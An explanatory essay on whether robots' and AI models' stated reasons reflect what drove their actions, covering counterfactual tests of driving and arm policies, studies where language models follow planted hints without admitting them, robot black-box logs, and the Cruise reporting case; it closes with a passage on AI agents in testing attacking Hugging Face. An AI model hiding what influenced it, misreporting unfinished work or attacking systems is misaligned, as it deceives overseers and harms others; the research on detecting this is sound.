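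Researchers may also find ways to get the benefit of reasoning while having robots write less of it out. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that making reasoning longer or more explicit doesn't help a policy by itself. Reasoning helps when it is reliable, relevant to the action, and built into training so that it shapes what the policy learns without slowing its output. A robot trained this way might act more sensibly while giving its operator less reasoning to read.

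### The four sources compared

| Source | Who writes the account | What the writer can see | Could it have influenced the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rule | A program, using a rule learned from the log | Past actions and the conditions that someone chose to record | No |
| Human expert | A program, using a decision tree based on the expert's explanations | The expert sees videos of missions; the program sees the mission's status and history | No |
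| Narrator | A language model that did not choose the action | Logs, images or video, and any rules the developers supply | No |
| Text written before moving | The model that produces the movement | The instruction, the current image and the text it has already written | Yes, but the movement may not have depended on it |

An operator can check these sources against one another. If the candle robot's text always mentions its owner's tastes, but a rule fitted to its log depends on the tablecloth, the operator has a good reason to test the robot with the cloth removed. Agreement between a narrator and the robot's own text is weaker evidence, because the robot may have learned to write from a narrator.

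### Which model can speak for which part?

Google's current robots divide the work between a planning model and an action model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, selects which clothes to take, and sends the action model an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this into movements lasting a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. The planner also determines when each step is finished. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a later planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, calls action models as tools, just as it calls Google Search.

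By November 2026, robots with this design were working in factory trials. Infobae reports that Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted loose parts into trays on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in the order each vehicle required. A reasoning model followed the workflow while an action model controlled the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the system is available to Google's partners but not to the public. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* noted that Google was not about to sell robots to consumers when it released the previous version, either.

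Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner that Google introduced in July 2026, also talks to people. It can give a reasonable answer to "Why did you pack a rain jacket?" if the robot has saved the forecast and the planner's reasoning. The operator can check the forecast, but the planner is a neural network, so its stated reason for choosing the jacket has the same weakness as other text written before an action.

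The instruction that passes between the two models is more closely tied to what the robot did. It is in ordinary words, the robot can log it, and the action model receives it before moving the arm. An explanation such as "I took the jacket because the plan was to pack it" is therefore likely to be faithful, although the action model can also respond to other things in the image.

The planner has much less information for answering "Why did you crumple it?" It sent an instruction to pack the jacket, and the action model determined how the hands would fold it. If the action model wrote a trace, the planner could report what it contained. Otherwise, its answer would be a guess based on the images, as an outside observer's would be.

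In the Gemini Robotics Team's tests on a set of long tasks, 22 per cent of the steps failed. The planner chose a wrong plan or instruction in 9 per cent of steps and ended a step too early or too late in another 4 per cent. In another 9 per cent, the action model failed to do what the planner had asked. So about two-fifths of the failures arose in a part of the action for which the planner had no reasons of its own. When the planner ended a step too early, it might also report unfinished work as done, such as packing a jacket that was still on the floor.

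An operator would also need to know which planner was running at the time. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists announcements of two more Google models for robots, Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics in October and the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November. If a company replaced the planner between the morning's work and the evening's question, the new planner could use only what the old one had recorded in the log.

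The owner with the snapped candle would have to direct her question at the action model. One of Apollo's traces describes a hand making a "power grasp", a firm grip with the whole hand. A similar entry for the candle would point her to the grip, but it wouldn't explain why the network had used that grip on something so thin.

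## Are the reasons a robot states the ones that moved it?

If a robot writes "the owner would like candlelight" and then fetches the candles, its owner can read a reason but can't tell whether it had any effect. To find out, an engineer has to interfere. She changes the factor the robot cited, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the robot acts differently. Then she does the same with a factor the robot didn't mention. This gives her two probabilities to compare:

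C = P(the action changes | she changes the cited factor)

U = P(the action changes | she changes an uncited factor)

If the account is faithful, C should be well above U. An account that is only plausible can fail this test.

### Testing the candle robot

Suppose an engineer tests two robots, one running on the learned policy and the other on the goal tree. Both fetch candles for dinner on a white tablecloth, and both say they did it because the owner likes candlelight. She runs 50 dinners for each row of this table of invented results and counts how often the robot leaves the candles in the drawer.

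| What she changes | Learned policy | Goal tree |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's information says the owner dislikes candlelight | 3 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| The tablecloth is green | 47 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| The plates have a different pattern | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Nothing | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

For the learned policy, C is 3/50 = 0.06. If the uncited factor is the tablecloth, U is 47/50 = 0.94, so C − U is −0.88 and the robot named the wrong cause. For the goal tree, C − U is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

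The result depends on which uncited factor she picks. If she had compared the owner's tastes with the plates, the learned policy would have scored 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. She would know that the stated reason had almost no effect, but she wouldn't have found the tablecloth's effect. The last row matters because a robot may act differently a second time even when nothing has changed.

A stated reason can be true even when the difference is near zero. If changing the owner's tastes and changing the tablecloth each altered the action half the time, C − U would be zero, although the robot had named a real part of the cause. A robot might also have two sufficient reasons, such as a white cloth and a birthday in the calendar, so that changing either one alone would have no effect. The engineer should therefore look at both probabilities and at what the robot does instead. If it fetches more candles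 after being told that its owner dislikes candlelight, the action has changed, but not in the way the reason implies.

### Editing the world and editing the words

Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and writes that a fallen tree is blocking its lane. An engineer could remove the tree from the camera images, or leave it there and rewrite the sentence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallen tree to explain that faithful reasoning requires the car to carry straight on if the tree is absent.

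They also define a stricter standard, *mechanistic faithfulness*, under which what the car sees may affect its action only through the written steps. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever its cameras show.

A car passes the image test but fails the text test if it stays in its lane when someone removes the tree from the images, yet still changes lanes when someone deletes the sentence about the tree. In that case, the tree caused the lane change and the sentence had no effect on it. The car's stated reason is still correct, which may be all an operator needs when she asks about a past action. But she couldn't have prevented the lane change by correcting the text, and nothing ensures that the text will be right next time.

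### What happens when researchers rewrite a car's reasons?

Driving models suit these tests because several write a reason before they plan a path, so researchers can change the reason and measure how far the path moves. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four models and had each one plan its path again. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, changed the stated decision, or inserted a decision from another scene.

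Any change of wording might disturb a network, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

This resembles C − U, but is measured in metres. The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. The last column gives the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras, for comparison.

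| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with the wrong decision did. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. Changing the meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but the largest shift in its path was only about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between text and path is weak. But blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, because it removes everything the car can see. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path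 an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, about the width of a car.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that reasoning text influenced ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. They took a piece of reasoning that had made the model brake and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty simulated street. It shortened the planned path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.437 metres. When they shuffled its words into nonsense, the figures were 81.4 per cent and 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original text.

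Comparing ORION's text with its driving would not have revealed this. At low speeds, when the text called for acceleration, the driving agreed with it 96.5 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the text and the movement both responding to the same images. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, AutoVLA similarly went in the direction it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, even though swapping in another scene's decision barely changed its path. So an operator whose log shows that a robot always did what it wrote can't conclude that the writing had any influence.

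Alpamayo-1.5 is the most promising of these models. On the empty street, it planned to travel 0.391 metres less over the next two seconds when Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a car ahead, and 0.083 metres more when they inserted one telling it to accelerate. The model normally stopped for a pedestrian near the kerb, but when they kept inserting text that said the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. They warn that these effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model.

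Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo-1.5 named a side to steer toward, it ended up on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. Some of the mismatches may be less contradictory than they look, since a car that nudges right on a road bending left could still finish to the left of where it started. Even so, an operator has better grounds for believing this model's reasons for braking than its reasons for moving sideways.

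Improving the text can also improve the driving. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a separate program to predict when Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning was going wrong and guide it towards better wording, without changing the driving model. A language model judged 90.0 per cent of the reasoning correct, up from 75.9 per cent. In the 300 simulated drives that had gone worst without the program, collisions fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Across all 888 drives, the fall was too small to be statistically significant.

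### Removing the object instead of the sentence

Manalu and colleagues also used image software to erase the object that each model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and then had the model write and plan again. They did this for 425 objects across three models. The new text never described the missing object as still there, so the models' reasons at least depended on what was in the images. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its planned path stayed roughly the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

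An operator could ask the car a conditional question instead of editing its images. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer such questions. They call an object *active* if removing it would change what the car does. A green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is *dormant*, because the pedestrian would affect the car by stepping into the road. A parked van that could not affect the car is a *distractor*. The models had to tell the three types apart and predict, for example, whether the car would still have gone through if the light had been red.

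The best of 13 models correctly answered 70.6 per cent of the questions about imagined changes, and four did worse than chance. The researchers also had models plan a path under the same changes. Models that answered better did not plan better, and most either overreacted or kept to their original path. A language model and a set of physical checks produced the paths used as correct answers, since nobody can record what would have happened. Still, a robot may say "I would have stopped" when its policy would have kept it moving.

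Training experiments support a similar conclusion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with different kinds of information left out. Planning scores changed little without the written reasoning, but a lot without the car's own motion and route. A model trained only on a text description of that motion and route planned as well as one that also had images and reasoning. Manalu and colleagues object that this shows whether training on reasoning helps, not whether a finished model depends on the text it writes, which their own edits test directly.

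### The arm that writes "release" and closes its hand

DeepThinkVLA controls a simulated robot arm and writes a short text before each group of ten movements. Karnik and colleagues corrected its reasoning in the same way as the car's. Its statements about whether the arm was holding something went from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent correct, but the arm's task completion rate did not improve, going from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent.

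They then compared the uncorrected text with the movement of the robot's fingers. After the robot stated an intention to grasp or release, its fingers moved the right way 9.0 per cent of the time, the wrong way 14.9 per cent, and no more than two millimetres in the remaining 76.1 per cent. Some of the cases with little or no movement may be consistent with the text, since a robot still approaching a pot could write that it is going to grasp it. The statements about releasing are harder to explain this way, because the fingers closed after 23.7 per cent of them and opened after only 8.7 per cent.

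In another test, Karnik and colleagues replaced or removed the robot's text in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86 per cent of them with its own text, 89 per cent with corrected text, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text. None of the changes made a statistically significant difference to the success rate. The edits did change what the gripper did, but not in ways clearly related to what the new text said.

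Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from the same policy in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They changed object names in the instruction, the robot's reasoning, or both, for example replacing "stove" with "cream cheese box", and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
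| Names the wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction. Giving it the right reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, so the arm must have been using that reasoning. Its success rate was still 38 points below normal, while the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15.

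The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the picture doesn't show what the robot should do. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more or every task has the same form, naming the wrong object in the reasoning lowered the score by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues' replacement test could have missed an effect of that size, since it could only rule out effects larger than about ten points. DeepThinkVLA's text seems to affect which object the robot handles much more than how it moves its fingers. The text might therefore help an operator find out why the robot picked up the wrong object, but it would probably be less help in finding out why the robot dropped one.

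### When the arm cannot read the reasons

An engineer can sometimes tell from a robot's design whether its stated reasons guided its actions. *TacitVLA* (2026) presents a robot policy that learns from written reasoning during training but does not need any when it runs. The part that produces movements has no access to the reasoning text. If such a robot also wrote reasons for its log, those reasons might be correct, but they could not have guided the arm.

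*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained on written reasoning could keep the benefits without writing any at run time. So if a robot performs better after such training, as in Zawalski and colleagues' tests, that isn't evidence that its stated reasons led to its actions. Foutter and colleagues similarly distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved its paths even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

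Builders can also try to make a robot's actions match what it writes. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. As Karnik and colleagues describe it, the method keeps the plan fixed and selects actions that follow it from several candidates. The plan then influences what the robot does, because it helps rule out the other candidates. Foutter and colleagues instead trained a driving model with a program that rewards consistency between what the model sees, writes and does. They point out that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model could write a perfectly consistent explanation and still choose its action in some other way.

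### Do language models admit what influenced them?

Some robots use a language model to plan, so studies of language models are relevant to the planner's reasons even when they involve no robot. A common experiment puts a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the researchers know what influenced it and can check whether its explanation mentions the hint. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), earlier studies, including one by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, found that hints can shift a model's answers even when its chain of thought never mentions them.

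Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. These models write a long "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. In 10,506 cases, a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The answer gave no sign of the hint in more than half of these cases, and neither text mentioned it in 11.8 per cent. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 94.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

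The figures depend on what researchers count as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic methods to the same kind of material and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. For at least some models, though, the gap between thinking and answers was too wide to be explained by the choice of method. A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in 93 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts and in none of its answers.

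*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models would admit to being influenced by a reason planted in their thinking text. For example, the planted text might tell a model to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The paper concludes that such text shapes the models' answers but that the models won't say so. An operator is in much the same situation when she asks a planner why it left something out and it gives a reason other than the true one, which is in text the planner produced earlier.

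Suppose a robot's planner packs a rain jacket because the owner's brother remarked that he always takes one. The planner might tell the owner that the forecast was bad, while the brother's remark appears in its saved thinking. She would learn more from the saved thinking than from the answer, though the remark might be missing from both. Since the models differ so much, she would also need results for the planner in her robot.

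These experiments provide less evidence about the learned policy that controls a robot's movements. The hints were sentences, which the model could put into words, but a learned policy may respond to a patch of white cloth or a slight change in the weight on its wrist, and it may have no means of describing either. Researchers also knew about the hints because they planted them, whereas the candle robot's owner has no reason to suspect the tablecloth.

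### Can a model observe its own state?

An account could be faithful without written reasoning if the network could report directly on its own internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, add it to the network while it is running, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In one example, where the pattern stood for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported that something seemed to have been injected and correctly identified it.

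The models managed this only some of the time. To guard against lucky guesses, the researcher in the version published in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials contain no injected thought, so a model that always says yes will often be wrong. Even the successful answers contained doubtful details. Claude said the injected thought stood out unnaturally, but the researchers suspect that it embellished this detail because of how they worded the question.

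The experiment still matters because it shows that a model's report about itself can depend on its internal state and not just on what sounds likely. For a robot, though, detecting a concept is very different from identifying why an arm moved, especially when a separate action model moved it. The reports also mix real observation with invention, and an operator can't easily tell which is which.

### People explain choices they never made

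People face a similar problem with their own reasons. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called *choice blindness*. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the experiment. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

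Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that after most of the other swaps, they seemed to accept the photograph and gave reasons for choosing it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* notes that some cited features that only the rejected face had. Those features could not have been the reason for their original choice. Others mentioned features that didn't match the photograph in their hand.

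These explanations are confabulations, yet *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between them and explanations of real choices in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. One possible explanation is that people work out some of their reasons by interpreting the evidence in front of them, much as an observer would. A narrator that explains a robot's log has only this method. An engineer could try the card trick on it by changing "fetched candles" to "switched on the lamp" in a copy of the log. If the narrator explained the lamp just as confidently, she would know that its reasons came from the log entry and not from the robot's decision.

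People's stated reasons for planned actions are still often good enough, and other people rely on them all the time. If a man says he is going out because there is no milk, and his wife tells him there is a carton behind the juice, he will probably stay at home. His reason passes the same test as the goal-tree robot's. A quick preference between two strangers' faces is much harder to explain accurately, because the person may never have formed a reason to remember.

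There are also signs that people notice more than they say. By the end of the experiment, participants had detected 30 per cent of the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents changes in people's pupils and behaviour as evidence that they register some swaps without reporting them. The language models that mention a hint in their thinking but not in their answers show a similar gap, although the causes may be quite different.

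The accuracy of people's explanations also doesn't tell us how far to believe a robot's explanations. A friend who is usually right about why she went out may be wrong about why she prefers one face. We have some experience of which questions people answer well, but we have to test robots to learn which ones they answer well. The results for Alpamayo-1.5 suggest that even a single model's explanations can deserve different degrees of trust for braking and steering.

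### When a task needs written reasoning

A robot's written reasons are more likely to be faithful if it can't do the task without them. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 study of language models in which Emmons and colleagues argue that if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without working through it in text, the steps that lead to the answer have to appear in that text. When they forced a wrong step into the reasoning, the final answer followed from it. Readers may still miss problems, though. Trinh and colleagues also cite Shiromani and Richter, who found that programs for monitoring a model's reasoning failed on exactly the cases where nothing else would have caught the mistake.

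This helps explain why results for robots differ so much from task to task. In Karnik and colleagues' replacement test, DeepThinkVLA's arm did as well without text as with it, so the text didn't have to contain anything useful. When Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA a wrong instruction in a scene that suited ten different tasks, only the text still named the right object, and the text had a large effect.

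The robot packing for London needs its planner's instruction to pack the rain jacket, because the action model doesn't receive the weather forecast. An engineer could check this by changing "rain jacket" to "sun hat" and watching what the robot picks up. But a robot can close its gripper on a candle without using any text, so the reason it gives for squeezing so hard might have had no effect on how hard it squeezed.

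## Is the log more reliable than the robot's own account?

An operator who doubts what a robot tells her will usually check its log. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) predicted that if a humanoid robot called Cog ever learned to hold a robust conversation, it would "rival its own monitors" as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling, and why, and might even become a better one. Dennett was helping a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build Cog, whose brain consisted of 64 processors, each roughly equivalent to a Macintosh II computer. The monitors let the team watch and record what every processor was doing, which Dennett compared to having electrodes permanently implanted in each neuron.

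Dennett thought the robot Cog's own statements might well become more trustworthy and informative than the recordings from its monitors. The recordings would run to gigabytes, and at first even Cog's designers would find them almost as hard to interpret as brain scans. Cog would also redesign itself as it learned, so its designers could no longer claim to know what it was doing just because they had built it.

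Both reasons apply well to today's learned policies, since even a full record of a network like OpenVLA's contains no stated reason for a movement. But Dennett's conclusion also assumes that the part of the robot that talks has access to what moved the rest of it. His reasons show that people would struggle to interpret the recordings, but they don't show that Cog would interpret its own workings any better.

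An account can be easier to understand than a log without being more accurate. Suppose the candle robot's log holds 3,000 readings of finger pressure and motor current, recorded as the candle snapped. The robot says, "I held it firmly so that I wouldn't drop it." Its owner understands this sentence at once, but not the readings. An engineer reading the log might discover that the hand kept squeezing because one finger's pressure sensor had stuck at zero, which the owner couldn't learn from the robot's answer.

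Dennett's case is stronger for Cog than for a robot with a separate narrator. The team planned to give Cog no ready-made language module and hoped it would learn language from the people around it. Words learned that way might be tied more closely to the states that control the robot's actions. The experiments with injected thoughts suggest that a network can sometimes report such states.

The log is usually more reliable about what happened, because software writes it at the time, before anyone has asked for an explanation. It helps explain why the robot acted only if it contains reasons. Many robots also compose their accounts from their logs. If ARMAR-7's answer matches its log, the operator knows that the robot found the right entry, but a mistake in that entry will appear in both.

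### A flight recorder for robots

Developers choose what goes into an ordinary log. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to do without one.

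Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard that anyone can use. By then, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project had built and tested recorders for robots including the e-puck and the MIRO. Under the draft, one record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, and a second summarises what the recorder holds. The rest contain the robot's data, which can include motor commands, the positions the motors reached, sensor readings, camera images, sound, user commands, and the robot's replies and decisions.

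Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. The draft also aims to help robots answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to read its own recorder to do so, which would break the one-way rule. A separate program could avoid this conflict by answering from a copy of the recorded data.

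A decision entry consists of a four-digit code and a space for the reason, but manufacturers may leave the reason blank or omit decisions altogether. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that the black box would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made an incorrect decision. The claim concerns robots with a separate program for ethical reasoning. The recorder would save that program's successive states, so the claim is reasonable for these robots, as it is for a robot with a goal tree. But the manufacturer of a robot with a learned policy could fill the space with a narrator's guess. The log would then contain a plausible reason beside an exact time, and an operator might trust it more than the same sentence spoken aloud.

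### What can a log get wrong?

A robot can't record what it fails to detect. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The robot's log contains no fall, so if her family asked whether Rose had fallen, it could truthfully reply that it had no record of one. The log does show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to sensors around the home, and that it asked aloud for help with this. It doesn't show that disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. The investigators learn from the cleaner that she regularly wiped the robot down.

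Events can also fall between entries. The draft standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors about once every two seconds, and camera images about once every ten. A candle can snap in much less than two seconds, so the log might show a hand closing on a whole candle in one entry and holding half of it in the next, with no reading from the moment of greatest pressure.

Recording more often fills the memory sooner, and a full recorder replaces its oldest entries with new ones. At the suggested rates it writes 36 entries a minute, so a recorder with room for 400 would keep only the last 11 minutes. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, while those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds. A memory pruned by relevance, like ARMAR-7's, might still include a record of a plate broken that morning. With a recorder that deletes purely by age, an operator who asks about the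 plate in the evening may be too late unless someone has copied the data.

Clocks cause subtler mistakes. Suppose the owner's phone records that she asked for candles at 18:01, and the robot fetches them at 18:02. If the robot's clock is two minutes slow, its log will show that it fetched them at 18:00, apparently without being asked. In the draft, each entry of robot data therefore includes both the recorder's time and the robot's time. The draft's sample log contains a wrong time, probably a copying slip. A command to run has the same timestamp as an earlier command to halt, but the entries just before and after it have timestamps more than ten seconds later. The error is visible from the order of the entries, but sorting them by time would hide it.

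Some log entries record a robot's interpretation as fact. In another of the draft's examples, a robot turns left and records "obstacle detected" as the reason. The same entry includes readings from eight infrared sensors, two of which differ from the rest, so an investigator can check whether anything was there. Without sensor readings, the investigator couldn't tell a false detection from a real one using the log.

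An operator may also need to know whether a person was controlling the robot remotely. If a person was moving the hand when the candle snapped, the policy didn't choose the grip, and any reason the robot gave for it would be false. The draft can store typed or spoken commands, and manufacturers can add their own fields. But it has no standard field for who was in control, and the motor readings could look the same either way.

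### Has anyone changed the log?

Each entry in the draft ends with a *checksum*, a short code that the recorder calculates from the entry's contents. If a fault garbles the entry, the code no longer matches. The checksum offers little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new code for it.

A *hash chain* makes such changes easier to detect. The recorder calculates each code from the entry and the code before it, so a change to one entry affects every later code. Here is a toy version for three readings of the candle robot's grip, in newtons:

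code = remainder of (31 × previous code + reading) ÷ 97

The chain starts from an agreed value of 5, so the first code is the remainder of (31 × 5 + 12) ÷ 97, which is 70.

| Entry | Original reading | Original code | Edited reading | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 70 | 12 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 | 20 | 56 |
| 3 | 15 | 43 | 15 | 5 |

Suppose someone changes the second reading from 40 to 20 to make the grip look gentler. If they leave the codes alone, the second code no longer matches. If they recalculate the codes, all three entries match again, but the chain ends in 5 instead of 43. The owner can detect this only if someone outside the robot, such as an insurer, kept a copy of the 43.

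The toy formula is easy to cheat, because changing the third reading to 53 as well would bring the last code back to 43. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, which make it practically impossible to find a different entry that gives the same code. The outside copy also protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. If the robot sends out a code once an hour, a person who controls the robot could still rewrite any entries made since it last sent one.

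A hash chain provides no evidence that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the sensor read 40 newtons when the real force was 90, the chain preserves the reading of 40.

### A staged accident with a missing sensor

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box in a staged accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Volunteers played warehouse workers, and one of them, "Paul", wore a powered frame that helps the wearer bend their arms and lift things. Two more volunteers, who had not seen the accident, then interviewed everyone involved and examined the log.

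The recorder was supposed to store 12 values every second, including elbow positions, signals from Paul's arm muscles, and the frame's decisions to move. A fault that day kept the muscle signals out of the log.

In the story, Paul's colleague Mike fell during an argument and accused Paul of using the frame's strength to push him. Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul, but without the muscle signals the investigators had little confidence that he hadn't pushed Mike. The log also had only one reading per second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

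Later, while Paul was working alone, a box fell on his face. He said the frame had stopped responding, but his manager thought Paul might have made a wrong movement because he was still upset. The log showed every value dropping to zero, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it. But the log couldn't show that Paul had ignored advice to take a break and had started again without a supervisor, which came out in the interviews.

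In the trial, the log settled one dispute between witnesses but left another open. The trial doesn't show how much the log helped, because no other team investigated without it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't repeat such an event exactly. The frame gave no account of its own, so the investigators compared the log with what people told them. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who work on the same project, also describe the recorder's data as one part of a wider investigation.

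### A complete video and an incomplete report

Even a good recording is of little use if the people who hold it leave out important facts when they report what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system failed to register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (about six metres).

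According to Cruise, the car had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. If asked why it moved off again, the car could have replied that it was pulling over after a side impact. That answer might have been faithful, and it would have matched the car's stored conclusion, but both the answer and the stored conclusion would have been wrong about the collision, which could be checked using the cameras.

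Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed regulators and city officials on 3 October (Cruise, 2024). In meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), California's Department of Motor Vehicles and others, staff intended to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably interrupted or blurred the video in three meetings. Even when the video played properly, the dragging was easy to miss, according to two people quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024).

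That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that was supposed to cover events before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, and it showed the dragging. But Cruise didn't correct the written report, and a further report ten days after the crash didn't fix the omission either.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Smith (2024) had already pointed out that the law firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

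The company's records of its own conduct had gaps too. Its incident database recorded which employees had opened it but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene. A forensic review couldn't establish for certain which video staff had shown to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A robot's operator may likewise be unable to tell who has seen or shared its log.

### Working out motives from messages

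A video or a list of movements doesn't show why a robot acted. A 2026 case involving software agents, not robots, shows how much the agents' own words can add. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

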